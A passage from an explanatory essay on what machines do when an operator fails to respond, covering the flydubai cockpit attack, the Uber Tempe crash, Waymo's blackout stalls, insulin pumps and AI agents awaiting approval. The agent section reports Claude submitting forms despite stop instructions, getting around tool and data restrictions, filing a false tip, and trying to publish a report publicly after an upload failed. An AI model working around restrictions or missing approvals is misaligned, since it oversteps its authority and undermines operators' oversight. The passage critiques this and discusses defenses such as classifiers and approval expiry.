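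If the backup is a person, the first operator should ask for control back rather than take it, using the same spoken exchange as for any other handover. The backup then decides whether to return it. This is slower than pressing a button, but it prevents control from going back and forth as it did on Air France 447.

### A hostile operator

All of these safeguards depend on everyone involved wanting the aircraft to land safely, which the co-pilot of flydubai flight FZ1073 from Dubai to Tel Aviv allegedly did not want on 30 September 2026.

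The first official account came three days later. In WAM's *Planning, attempted terrorist act behind flydubai flight FZ1073 incident* (2026), the Attorney-General of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) said that the co-pilot had attacked the captain with a crash axe and tried to take control. Fuller findings followed on 9 October and differ from early reports in several ways. The table draws on Khaleej Times' *Flydubai investigation* (2026) and on Gulf News' *flydubai pilot reveals what happened in cockpit*, which appeared two days after the attack.

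| | Early reports | Prosecutors' findings of 9 October |
|---|---|---|
| The event | The airline called it an "altercation" | The co-pilot planned to crash into a passenger terminal at Ben Gurion Airport |
| The weapon | Witnesses described a stabbing | An emergency axe, which matches the captain's injuries |
| How help got in | The captain opened the door | A pilot due to fly the return leg saw the door repeatedly opening and closing, and got in with the access code |
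| Who landed the aircraft | Some reports credited a passenger with no flying experience | The captain and co-pilot assigned to the return flight |

Both accounts of how help got in may be true. In The National's *Inside flydubai Flight 1073* (2026), the captain, Smit Machchhar, recalled several attempts to open the door between periods of unconsciousness, which would explain why the door kept moving. He also said he was unsure of the order of events.

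The findings so far are a prosecutor's account. Pavithran's *flydubai incident* reports that the co-pilot confessed in the presence of a lawyer and claimed to have acted alone, but investigators are still checking for accomplices and reviewing recordings. India's investigators were still waiting for documents from the UAE on 20 November, according to Khaleej Times' *India sends mutual legal assistance request to UAE* (2026). The attack took place in Saudi airspace, and Saudi Arabia has opened a separate safety investigation. The Indian Express' *Flydubai cockpit attack* cites one person close to the matter who was unsure whether Saudi Arabia would publish its findings. Until investigators release the flight data, nobody outside the investigations can tell how much of the dive came from the co-pilot's inputs, or whether both pilots ever moved the controls at once.

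A no-response rule could not have helped on the Germanwings flight, because the co-pilot was able to respond. He could have answered every prompt, passed any fitness test and pressed any button that gave priority to the last person to press it. Leases have the same weakness, because a hostile controller can renew its lease on time and hold a valid number.

Computer scientists distinguish a controller that stops, called a crash failure, from one that may lie or act maliciously, called a Byzantine failure. A lease handles the first, but the second is harder. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) proves that without unforgeable signatures on messages, a group needs at least four members to agree reliably despite one traitor. A cockpit has only two pilots, and if one pushes on the controls while the other pulls, a computer that sees only their inputs cannot tell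 which of them is trying to save the aircraft.

People who can get into the cockpit can often tell at once who needs to be restrained. The pilot who entered the flydubai cockpit saw one man attacking another with an axe, and a cabin crew member and several passengers helped restrain the attacker. But the aircraft had two more pilots on board only because they were due to fly it back. There was also very little time, as early flight-tracking data showed a loss of more than 14,000 feet in about 29 seconds. At that rate, an aircraft at 35,000 feet would reach the ground in little more than a minute.

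The rule that a crew member must sit in the cockpit when one pilot leaves would not have applied. The Tribune's *Aviation after flydubai scare* points out that such rules address a pilot left alone, but in this case both pilots were already inside. One-pilot cruise would make an attack even easier, since the pilot at the controls would have nobody to overpower.

An automatic system that prevented the plane from diving and could not be switched off might have helped, but it would also override an honest pilot whenever its sensors were wrong. Letting someone on the ground lock out the cockpit would protect against a hostile pilot, but it would give attackers a new target and would not work if the link failed.

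Airline executives have acknowledged that a rogue pilot is hard to guard against (Payne and Plucinska, 2026, *Airline chiefs say can't fully guard against rogue pilots after flydubai attack*). Israel has responded by tightening its vetting and nationality rules for foreign crews (The Times of Israel, 2026, *Flydubai flight lands in Tel Aviv for first time since thwarted attack*). Vetting at least happens before a pilot reaches the controls, but it is far from complete protection, since the flydubai co-pilot had passed all of the airline's checks in January.

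## Choosing a default so that the system does not freeze

Safeguards that prevent two controllers from commanding a machine at once can also leave it with no controller. A valve that rejects commands from a computer whose lease has expired stays in its current position until another computer takes over, which may be harmless or disastrous depending on whether the valve is open. A machine's default is what it does while nobody is controlling it, and a badly chosen default can freeze the whole system.

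Freezing has three common causes. An operator may be too startled to act, two parties may each wait for the other, or a machine may stop and request input that nobody provides. Startle wears off by itself, but the other two can last indefinitely unless something ends the wait.

### Startled pilots

Startle is a reflex reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a bang. Surprise is a mismatch between what someone expected and what happened, and it can occur in silence. The two often occur together in a cockpit, so experimenters have trouble telling them apart.

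*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* describes an experiment by Casner and colleagues, who tested 18 pilots on an aerodynamic stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded more slowly and followed procedures less accurately when the event came as a surprise. Casner and colleagues took no bodily measurements, so surprise, startle or both could explain the result. Landman and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, had 20 airline pilots recover from stalls in a simulator. Fewer followed the recovery procedure when they did not expect the stall.

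In a 2026 simulator study, *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, pilots responded to sounds as a second task while dealing with events in flight. They responded more slowly when they were more severely startled, even after allowing for differences between pilots and between events. But the most startling scenarios did not reliably slow pilots the most, probably because workload and manual flying also affected their response times.

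In these experiments pilots slowed down and made mistakes. Real danger may have stronger effects, as with the Air India Express co-pilot who could not let go of the control column.

A machine can help a startled operator by staying stable for a few seconds. The autopilot of Air France 447 instead disconnected, leaving a surprised pilot to fly by hand. A very loud prompt may also startle the person it is meant to alert, which is another reason to start with a quieter one if there is time.

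### Two parties waiting for each other

At a four-way stop in California, drivers who arrive at the same time give way to the car on their right. If four cars arrive from four directions at once, each driver has a car on the right, so all four must wait.

Computer scientists call this a deadlock. *System Deadlocks* (Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, 1971) lists four conditions that must all hold for one to occur: only one party at a time can use each resource, such as a patch of road; each party keeps what it has while waiting for more; nobody can take a resource from the party holding it; and the parties wait for each other in a circle. Breaking any one condition prevents the deadlock. At a blocked junction, a driver can reverse and give up some road, a police officer can order a car to move, or a fixed order of priority can break the circle.

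The simplest way to fix the order between a person and a machine is to set a time limit after which one of them must act. Only one of them should have a limit, or one limit should be clearly shorter than the other, because with equal limits both could take control at once. A standstill can also occur when it is unclear which of several backup operators is in charge.

Two parties can also each rely on the other to stop, so that neither does. This happened in the Uber crash in Tempe on 18 March 2018, which killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night. Experimental software was driving, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. The timings in the table come from the NTSB's accident report, except for the alert, which comes from *Blind Spot*.

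| Time before impact | The software | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Drives at close to 45 mph | Looks down towards a phone that is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian, but classifies her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a cyclist | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Determines that a collision is imminent, but does not brake hard | Still looking down |
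| About 1 s | Still does not brake hard | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Alerts the driver that the car is slowing down | Takes the wheel |
| 0.02 s | – | Begins to steer |

The software tracked the pedestrian for the whole 5.6 seconds but never predicted her path correctly. By the time it recognised the danger, the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent a collision. Uber had designed the car not to use emergency braking if this would only make a crash less severe, and relied on the driver to take control instead. The car therefore intervened least in the most serious emergencies, and the alert came too late for the driver to act on it.

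Hard braking could still have greatly reduced the impact speed. At 40 mph, the car was about 21.5 metres from the point of impact when the software detected an imminent collision. If the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to take effect and then slowed the car at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 22 mph instead of 39 mph.

According to *Blind Spot*, Uber's developers had disabled emergency manoeuvres, including braking, because the manoeuvres were erratic. But Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking during tests without fully replacing them, and had removed the second employee who used to ride in each car.

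The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It described the driver's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. Uber was therefore relying on attention that its software made less likely. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's emergency braking available again, put a second person back in the car and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time.

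### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's robotaxis have a more cautious default: they stop and ask. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to California's utilities regulator that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross. The cars then wait for an answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that the staff advise the cars but do not drive them.

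The arrangement worked for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to arrive much faster than usual, and answers took longer. Some cars waited for answers at dark junctions, and others stopped in the middle of them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm.

The cars could usually manage by themselves. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a public account of the day, reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The filing lists 829 cars in the affected area and 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The car drove on after over 96% of these stops, some of which had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. A few later accounts misreported the 1,593 stops as more than 1,500 stranded cars, though Waymo had only 829 in the area.

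A short stop can still do harm if an ambulance is behind it. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, a disabled Waymo delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine, and firefighters at a burning substation had to move a third before more crews could get in. A public transport vehicle was stuck for 41 minutes.

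During the blackout, emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the phone. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive. The hotline was meant to be the backup when a request went unanswered, but the blackout overwhelmed both the usual request channel and the hotline, just as a loss of cabin pressure can disable both pilots.

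The city received most of its reports about robotaxis between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. Suspending it stopped new rides but did not free cars that were already stuck.

### How a queue grows

A request for help joins a queue, and a small imbalance between requests and answers soon makes the queue very long. If a requests arrive each minute and staff can answer s of them, then after t minutes

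requests waiting = (a − s)t

wait for a new request = (a − s)t / s

Suppose staff can answer 40 requests a minute but 100 arrive. After 10 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a request then will wait 15 minutes. These numbers are invented, as are those in the table, which compares ways to shorten the wait.

| Change | Requests waiting after 10 minutes | Wait for a new request |
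|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 15 min |
| Twice as many staff | 200 | 2.5 min |
| Half as many requests | 100 | 2.5 min |
| 60% fewer requests | 0 | None |
| Cars decide for themselves after 2 minutes | 200 | At most 2 min |

Most of the benefit comes from acting early. If requests fall to 20 a minute after 10 minutes, staff need another 30 minutes to clear the backlog. If they fall after 2 minutes, only 120 requests are waiting, and staff clear them in 6 minutes.

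Unlike the other changes, the time limit in the last row stops the wait from growing however long the surge lasts. Each minute, 40 cars get an answer and 60 stop waiting and decide alone, which is only as safe as the decisions they make. The 7,000 crossings suggest that these decisions are usually good, but a human confirmed some of those crossings, and the cars presumably asked about the harder junctions. The success rate at the other junctions would therefore overstate how well the cars would do alone at the ones they asked about.

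Delays in a real queue can be longer than the formula predicts. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so staff may have had to free particular cars first. Answering requests in order of arrival could waste time on a car that has permission to go but is still blocked. Smith suspects that the industry's systems for sorting requests are inadequate and make delays longer than the staff shortage alone would.

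### Changes, criticism and a similar failure in Wuhan

Waymo told the regulator that an alert now warns its staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. This allows staff to act sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was new, and had not yet adapted them to a much larger fleet.

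Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the problem was an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for rules to guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophe. Both experts think companies should need further permits as their fleets grow.

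Smith criticizes the default itself. He thinks a car that pauses in a live lane until someone answers, instead of reaching a minimal risk condition by itself, arguably belongs at Level 3, not Level 4. He also points out that a blackout could cut the wireless link, and then no number of remote staff would help.

At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised and took responsibility for failures of communication. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), the company said it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. It described better emergency staffing but gave no figures for the extra staff. The local transport authority, SFCTA, says Waymo would not disclose how long its stopped cars had blocked traffic. Since July 2026, California law has required companies to let first responders reach a human within 30 seconds. The rule covers their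 calls and does not limit how long a car may wait for an answer.

On 31 March, four weeks after the hearing, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis halted in Wuhan, China. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes a passenger who saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. Other passengers were afraid to get out because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road.

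The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) that the robotaxis in Wuhan stopped where they were because they had lost contact with Baidu's servers. Several vehicles hit the stationary robotaxis from behind, and one passenger was stuck for nearly two hours. Stopping in lane is risky even for one car, and in this case a single lost connection made a whole fleet do it at the same time.

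China then suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*. The country was already preparing a mandatory safety standard. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) describes a draft that would limit remote help for Level 4 vehicles to situations the system cannot handle, such as collisions and malfunctions. By June, the draft required a car to cope on its own if the connection was unstable or remote help failed, according to 凤凰网. The final standard covers remote assistance and takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to TechNode.

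### Comparing the defaults

When nobody answers, a machine can stop, stay in its current state, continue with its plan, return to an earlier position or take a limited action of its own.

| Default | Suits a system that | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Is safe when stationary and can stop quickly | It may block others or be hit |
| Hold | Is safe as it is and has plenty of fuel or power | Reserves run out |
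| Continue | Has a plan that is still valid, and would be in more danger if it stopped | The situation may have changed |
| Retreat | Has a safe place within reach | The way back may be blocked or take too much energy |
| Act within limits | Can reduce the danger with a small step that someone can undo later | The step may be too weak, or wrong |

Holding keeps every option open at first, but it uses up fuel or battery charge. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic near the Presidio after the San Francisco fireworks on 4 July 2026, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that some idled until their batteries were empty and then blocked the road for hours. A waiting car, like a circling drone, has to leave while it can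 still reach a safe place.

Continuing can also be dangerous. On 8 May 2026, a police officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), passing vehicles then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a collision. It in effect treated the absence of a signal as permission to go. A safer default would have kept the last instruction in force until the officer gave another. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating the software in November.

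Correcting one default can expose a weakness in another. In 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. On 18 November, its cars in San Francisco stopped at flooded junctions and blocked them, and the company paused the service there, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Stopping is better than driving into deep water, but a car that turned back before the junction would neither enter the water nor block traffic.

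A machine can also move from one default to another if the operator still does not respond. A robotaxi approaching a traffic light that is out could stop before the junction, where waiting does less harm, and ask for confirmation. After two minutes without an answer, it could treat the junction as a four-way stop and cross if traffic is light, or turn onto a side street and park if the junction is too busy. The designer should then work out what happens if every robotaxi in the district tries to park this way, because a side street has room for only a few of them.

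### Insulin pumps that stop by themselves

Some insulin pumps have a default limited in both time and effect. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control their blood glucose, but too much insulin can lower it so far that they have a seizure or lose consciousness. The danger is greatest at night, when they may sleep through an alarm.

An insulin pump with a threshold-suspend function receives readings from a glucose sensor under the skin. When glucose falls to a set level, the pump sounds an alarm and stops delivering insulin. The wearer can restart delivery at once. If the wearer does not respond, delivery stays off for two hours and then resumes.

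Bergenstal and colleagues (2013) tested automatic insulin suspension in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*. For three months, 247 people who had experienced low glucose at night used a pump with a sensor, and a randomly chosen half also had automatic suspension. The comparison is particularly useful for a no-response rule because both groups had sensors that could warn them, but only one had the fallback.

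| Result over three months | Without suspension | With suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Night-time episodes of low glucose per person per week | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Severe episodes, in which the person needed help | 4 | 0 |

A measure combining the depth and duration of low glucose at night was 37.5% smaller with suspension. Four severe episodes are too few to prove that the pumps prevent them, but the reduction in milder ones is convincing. Average glucose control over the three months was about the same in both groups, so suspension did not cause persistently high glucose.

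Ly and colleagues (2013) found a larger effect among 95 people who had difficulty noticing when their glucose was low. In *Effect of Sensor-Augmented Insulin Pump Therapy and Automated Insulin Suspension*, the adjusted rate of moderate and severe episodes was 9.5 per 100 patient-months with suspension and 34.2 with an ordinary pump. Some of the benefit may have come from the sensor alarms, because the ordinary pumps had no sensor. The comparison is also less certain because the suspension group had had far more episodes before the trial.

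The two-hour limit protects the wearer if the sensor is wrong. Going without insulin for many hours can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, but a two-hour gap usually does little harm. In the trial by Bergenstal and colleagues, pumps stayed off for the full two hours 1,438 times at night. Glucose afterwards averaged about 93 milligrams per decilitre, within the normal range.

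Newer pumps suspend insulin delivery when they predict that glucose will fall too low, then resume when it starts to rise. *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Reduces Hypoglycemia* (Forlenza and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial in which 103 people used a pump with this function for three weeks and one without it for another three. Their glucose was low 2.6% of the time with prediction and 3.2% without.

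Suspending insulin delivery works slowly because insulin already in the body keeps acting for hours. A person unconscious from low glucose needs sugar or an injection of glucagon, a hormone that raises blood glucose. The pump can supply neither, so somebody else in the house still has to hear the alarm.

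## When an AI agent asks for approval and nobody answers

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task on a computer by itself, such as editing files, running commands or filling in web forms. Developers often make it stop and ask for approval before a risky step. If nobody answers, the agent can wait more easily than a circling drone, because it uses almost no resources while paused and can stay that way all night. But the task remains unfinished, and the data it depends on may change during the wait.

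### How an agent pauses

The language model produces a request, such as a command to delete a file, and ordinary software around the model carries it out. That software can check each request against a list of actions that need approval. When it finds a match, it saves the state of the task, sends a prompt to the operator and holds the command until an answer arrives.

Telling the model to stop is less reliable. Anthropic tested its model Claude Haiku 4.5 with instructions to stop before the final submission. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model submitted several times by mistake because it predicted that another confirmation page would follow. Software that held the submission back would not have relied on the model's prediction, but it can be hard to tell in advance which click is final on someone else's website.

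Suppose an online shop's AI agent is about to cancel 1,200 overdue orders (those still unpaid after 30 days) in the live database. It asks for approval at 17:00, but the operator has just gone home. The agent could wait until morning, ask someone else, do only the harmless part of the job, abandon the task, or go ahead without approval.

Waiting does little harm if nothing depends on the cancellations before morning. If something does, the agent can call a backup operator, but an on-call engineer who doesn't know why the orders should be cancelled may approve the request because it looks routine. While it waits for either person, the agent can usually do work that doesn't change the live database, such as testing the cancellations on a copy.

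Abandoning the task is safe only if the agent first reverses any preparatory changes that would cause harm if left in place. If it had closed the shop's payment page to prepare for the change, it would have to reopen the page, or the shop would lose a night's sales. Going ahead without an answer makes sense only if delay would do more harm than a wrong decision, and preferably only if somebody could undo the step. Cancelling the orders meets neither condition, because a night's delay does little harm and the shop cannot take back the cancellation emails sent to customers.

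### What happens when a request times out

Software for building agents leaves much of this choice to the developer. Temporal makes software that keeps long-running programs going through crashes. Its *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* describes an agent that pauses before a risky action and waits for approval for a time that the developer sets. The agent goes ahead if a person approves and cancels the action if the person refuses or the time runs out. This is management by consent with a time limit. The program also checks that each reply matches the pending request, which guards against late replies.

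In Agno, another framework for building agents, the developer sets a deadline and a policy for what happens when it passes. This is meant to keep workflows from waiting indefinitely, according to Agno's *Timeout*. The policy matters more than the deadline because it determines whether silence counts as permission or refusal.

Some frameworks focus on preserving the request until someone answers. Restate's *Approvals with Pause & Resume* describes agents that resume when approval arrives, even if the computers running them have restarted. The request therefore survives a crash, but the facts behind it may have changed by the time someone approves it.

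Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for approval by default before every file write and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that users therefore couldn't start a large task and walk away. In August 2026 the company made auto mode the default on most of its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how a classifier (an automated check) reviews each action in this mode and blocks the risky ones. Claude then usually finds a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to manual approvals if it cannot make progress. A task that runs into trouble overnight can therefore still end up waiting for a user who is asleep.

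### An approval that arrives the next morning

Suppose the shop's agent waits. Overnight, customers pay for 150 of the 1,200 overdue orders it asked to cancel, and another 90 orders become overdue. The operator comes in at 09:00, sees the request and approves it. Which orders are cancelled depends on how the agent wrote the command.

| Command | Orders cancelled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel every order on the 17:00 list | 1,200 | The shop cancels 150 orders that customers have now paid for |
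| Search again and cancel every overdue order | 1,140 | The shop cancels 90 orders that were not in the request |
| Cancel the orders on the list that are still overdue | 1,050 | The shop cancels only orders that the operator approved and nobody has paid for |

The last command checks each order again before cancelling it. The database has to do both in one indivisible step, because otherwise a customer could pay in between. If the check rules out some orders, the agent doesn't need to ask again, because it is doing less than the operator approved. For a change that must be made in full, such as moving money between two accounts, the agent should submit a new request if anything has changed.

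A fresh check catches only the changes that somebody thought to check for. If a manager emailed customers at 20:00 giving them another week to pay, the database would still list their orders as overdue and the agent would cancel them. An expiry time guards against such changes without anyone having to predict them. If the request expires at 18:00, a click at 09:00 has no effect. The agent has to read the data again and submit a new request, and by then the operator may have heard about the manager's email.

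An expiry time is not enough by itself either. Customers paid for about 9 of the listed orders an hour on average, so an agent that received approval at 17:59 and used the old list without checking it would still cancel around 9 paid orders.

An approval's time limit should run from when the agent reads the data, not from when the operator approves. An operator who approves at 17:05 may not realise that the job will start only at 02:00, when the data are nine hours old. The software should therefore check the expiry time again just before it runs the command. The limit should be shorter when the data change quickly, but a very short limit makes the agent ask repeatedly, and people stop reading requests that come too often.

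### Approval fatigue

Unanswered requests delay work. If an agent can work for 20 minutes before it needs approval and the operator is away for 16 hours, the agent sits idle for 15 hours and 40 minutes. According to Anthropic, the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight so their work is ready to review by morning, which would hardly be possible if somebody had to approve every command. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who keeps three or four sessions going at once and checks on them when he needs to.

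People can avoid reviewing prompts by approving them all or switching them off. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people had stopped reading them. But 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Sydney train drivers did much the same when they wedged a flag handle against the dead man's pedal.

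Anthropic also tested people's attention directly, in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. It then compared the testers' answers with auto mode's responses to the same commands. The table is derived from the totals Anthropic published.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
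| Auto mode blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the total only to 89.6%. The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A second human approver would not solve this, because two testers would together catch only about 25% even if they made their mistakes independently.

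Anthropic sells the product that did well in this comparison. The testers also worked in a practice environment where none of their own code was at risk, and programmers may be more careful with their own projects. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which normally makes people more careful. The gap is so large that I expect most of it would remain in a fairer test.

People may read a plan more carefully than a single command. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the difference may be that people have opinions about plans, whereas most single commands are harmless. Even so, the difference is a reason to ask about the whole job before the operator goes home. At 16:30, the shop's operator could have given the agent permission to cancel the orders on a given list at any time before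 18:00, if they were still overdue. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which would include changes to the shop's database.

These figures show what people did with the prompts they answered. Anthropic did not report how often a prompt went unanswered or for how long.

### Working around a missing answer

An agent that cannot get permission may find another way to finish the job. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude got around restrictions on tools and data or submitted forms that it should not have. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that the model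 works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given, and is changing Claude's training to make this less likely. Search Engine Journal describes obstacles such as a faulty tool, a fee and a length limit, but not an unanswered request. However, an agent that gets around a fee might also get around a missing approval.

Auto mode relies on Claude to look for another route after a block, but the second route can be worse than the first. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do.

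A useful test is whether the new route has the effect that needed approval. The shop's agent stays within its limits if it writes a report on the overdue orders while it waits, but not if it cancels them through the shop's administration website because the database command is still on hold.

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that, under the draft, a model should fail a task if completing it would break a rule. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* adds that any violation counts as a failure. Counting violations as failures could matter in training, because rewarding only finished tasks favours models that push past obstacles.

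The draft also requires models to stay within their authorised scope, and neither users nor the companies that deploy them can override this requirement, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). Microsoft has not yet trained its models on the draft and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027.

On these principles, an agent should presumably treat silence as a refusal and stop, since waiting does not give it more authority. But a no-response rule also needs to cover how long the agent should wait first and whom it should ask next. Stopping halfway through a database change may also leave the data in a worse state than finishing it would.

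### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law leaves a similar gap. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to override the system or stop it safely, and to stay aware that they may rely too much on its output. An agent that tidies up a shop's orders would not normally count as high-risk.

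These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, credit checks and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the same dates.

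When a system identifies people at a distance, for instance by matching faces in camera footage, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately verify and confirm a match before the organisation using the system acts on it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

For these systems, silence counts as a refusal, because one missing confirmation prevents action. Requiring two answers also makes a missing answer more likely. If each person independently answers in time 90% of the time, both do so only 81% of the time. Article 14 sets no time limit for either answer and does not require a substitute for someone who never replies, so an organisation that needs a quick decision has to arrange in advance for a third qualified person to be on call.

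## Testing whether a no-response rule works

A third reviewer on call helps only if that person answers, so the organisation should test the arrangement before relying on it. The same applies to every no-response rule, because most of its parts do nothing until something goes wrong, and a fault in them can go unnoticed for years.

An assessor needs evidence that the rule meets four requirements. It must act when the operator does not respond, which the dead man's pedal at Waterfall failed to do. It must rarely act when the operator is able to respond, because people switch off alarms that bother them. It must bring the system to a safe end state, and the middle lane of a ring road in Wuhan was not one. It must also leave exactly one controller in charge at each moment. The assessor has to check all four together, because a rule can easily meet one requirement by failing another. For example,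 a rule that stopped a ferry whenever its operator looked away would never miss a sleeping operator, but the ferry would stop so often that it could hardly ever complete a crossing.

### Event-sequence diagrams

An event-sequence diagram shows what could follow an initiating event, such as a pilot's collapse. It branches at each pivotal event, depending on whether that event happens, and every path leads to an end state. Roelen (2023), in *Baseline Risk Assessment Framework*, drew such diagrams for EASA's study of one-pilot cruise and proposed grading the end states in five classes, from no effect on safety to catastrophic.

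The diagram for a pilot who becomes incapacitated while alone at the controls has two pivotal events: someone or something detects the incapacitation, and the crew moves the pilot clear of the controls. The probability of each end state is the product of the probabilities along its path. The table uses invented probabilities of 95% for detection and 90% for moving the pilot.

| Path | End state | Share of cases |
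|---|---|---|
| Detected, and the crew moves the pilot | The flight continues | 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% |
| Detected, but the crew cannot move the pilot | The flight continues with restrictions | 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% |
| Not detected | The flight continues uncontrolled | 5% |

At the American rate of 0.45 total incapacitations per million hours, an uncontrolled flight would occur about once in 44 million hours. The diagram also shows that raising detection to 99% would prevent four in five of these flights, while a better way of moving the pilot would prevent none.

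A diagram covers only the branches people thought to include. This one has no branch for a resting pilot who does not wake up, although the tasks listed with it depend on that pilot entering the cockpit. If the resting pilot did not wake up in 2% of the detected cases, the share of flights with no working pilot would rise from 5% to 6.9%.

The probabilities may also be missing. Roelen intended to take them from the scientific literature and later parts of the study, but the *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes the scenarios in words without calculating how likely each end state was. This was enough to identify weaknesses but not to quantify the risk.

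### Simulator trials

Testers can tell an operator in a simulator not to respond. After the Waterfall accident, police volunteers pretended to be unconscious and exposed a weakness in the pedal that ordinary tests had missed. But acting is an imperfect test, because someone pretending to be asleep does not wake up groggy, and a backup operator in a simulator expects trouble.

*Detailed Research and Test Activity Plan* (Buch, 2023) describes planned trials of one-pilot cruise with ten two-pilot crews. Each crew would fly once with two pilots at the controls throughout and once with a period of one-pilot cruise. The order would vary between crews so that practice did not favour either arrangement. After each flight, the researchers would watch a video recording with the crew, because pilots who have misunderstood a situation may not know it and so cannot rate their own awareness reliably.

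The plan was to gain qualitative insight, a realistic aim for ten crews. If a rule fails each trial with probability p, it passes all n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A rule that fails one time in ten therefore has a 35% chance of passing all ten trials. The table gives the highest failure rate at which a rule would still have at least a 5% chance of passing every trial.

| Trials, all successful | Highest failure rate still plausible |
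|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

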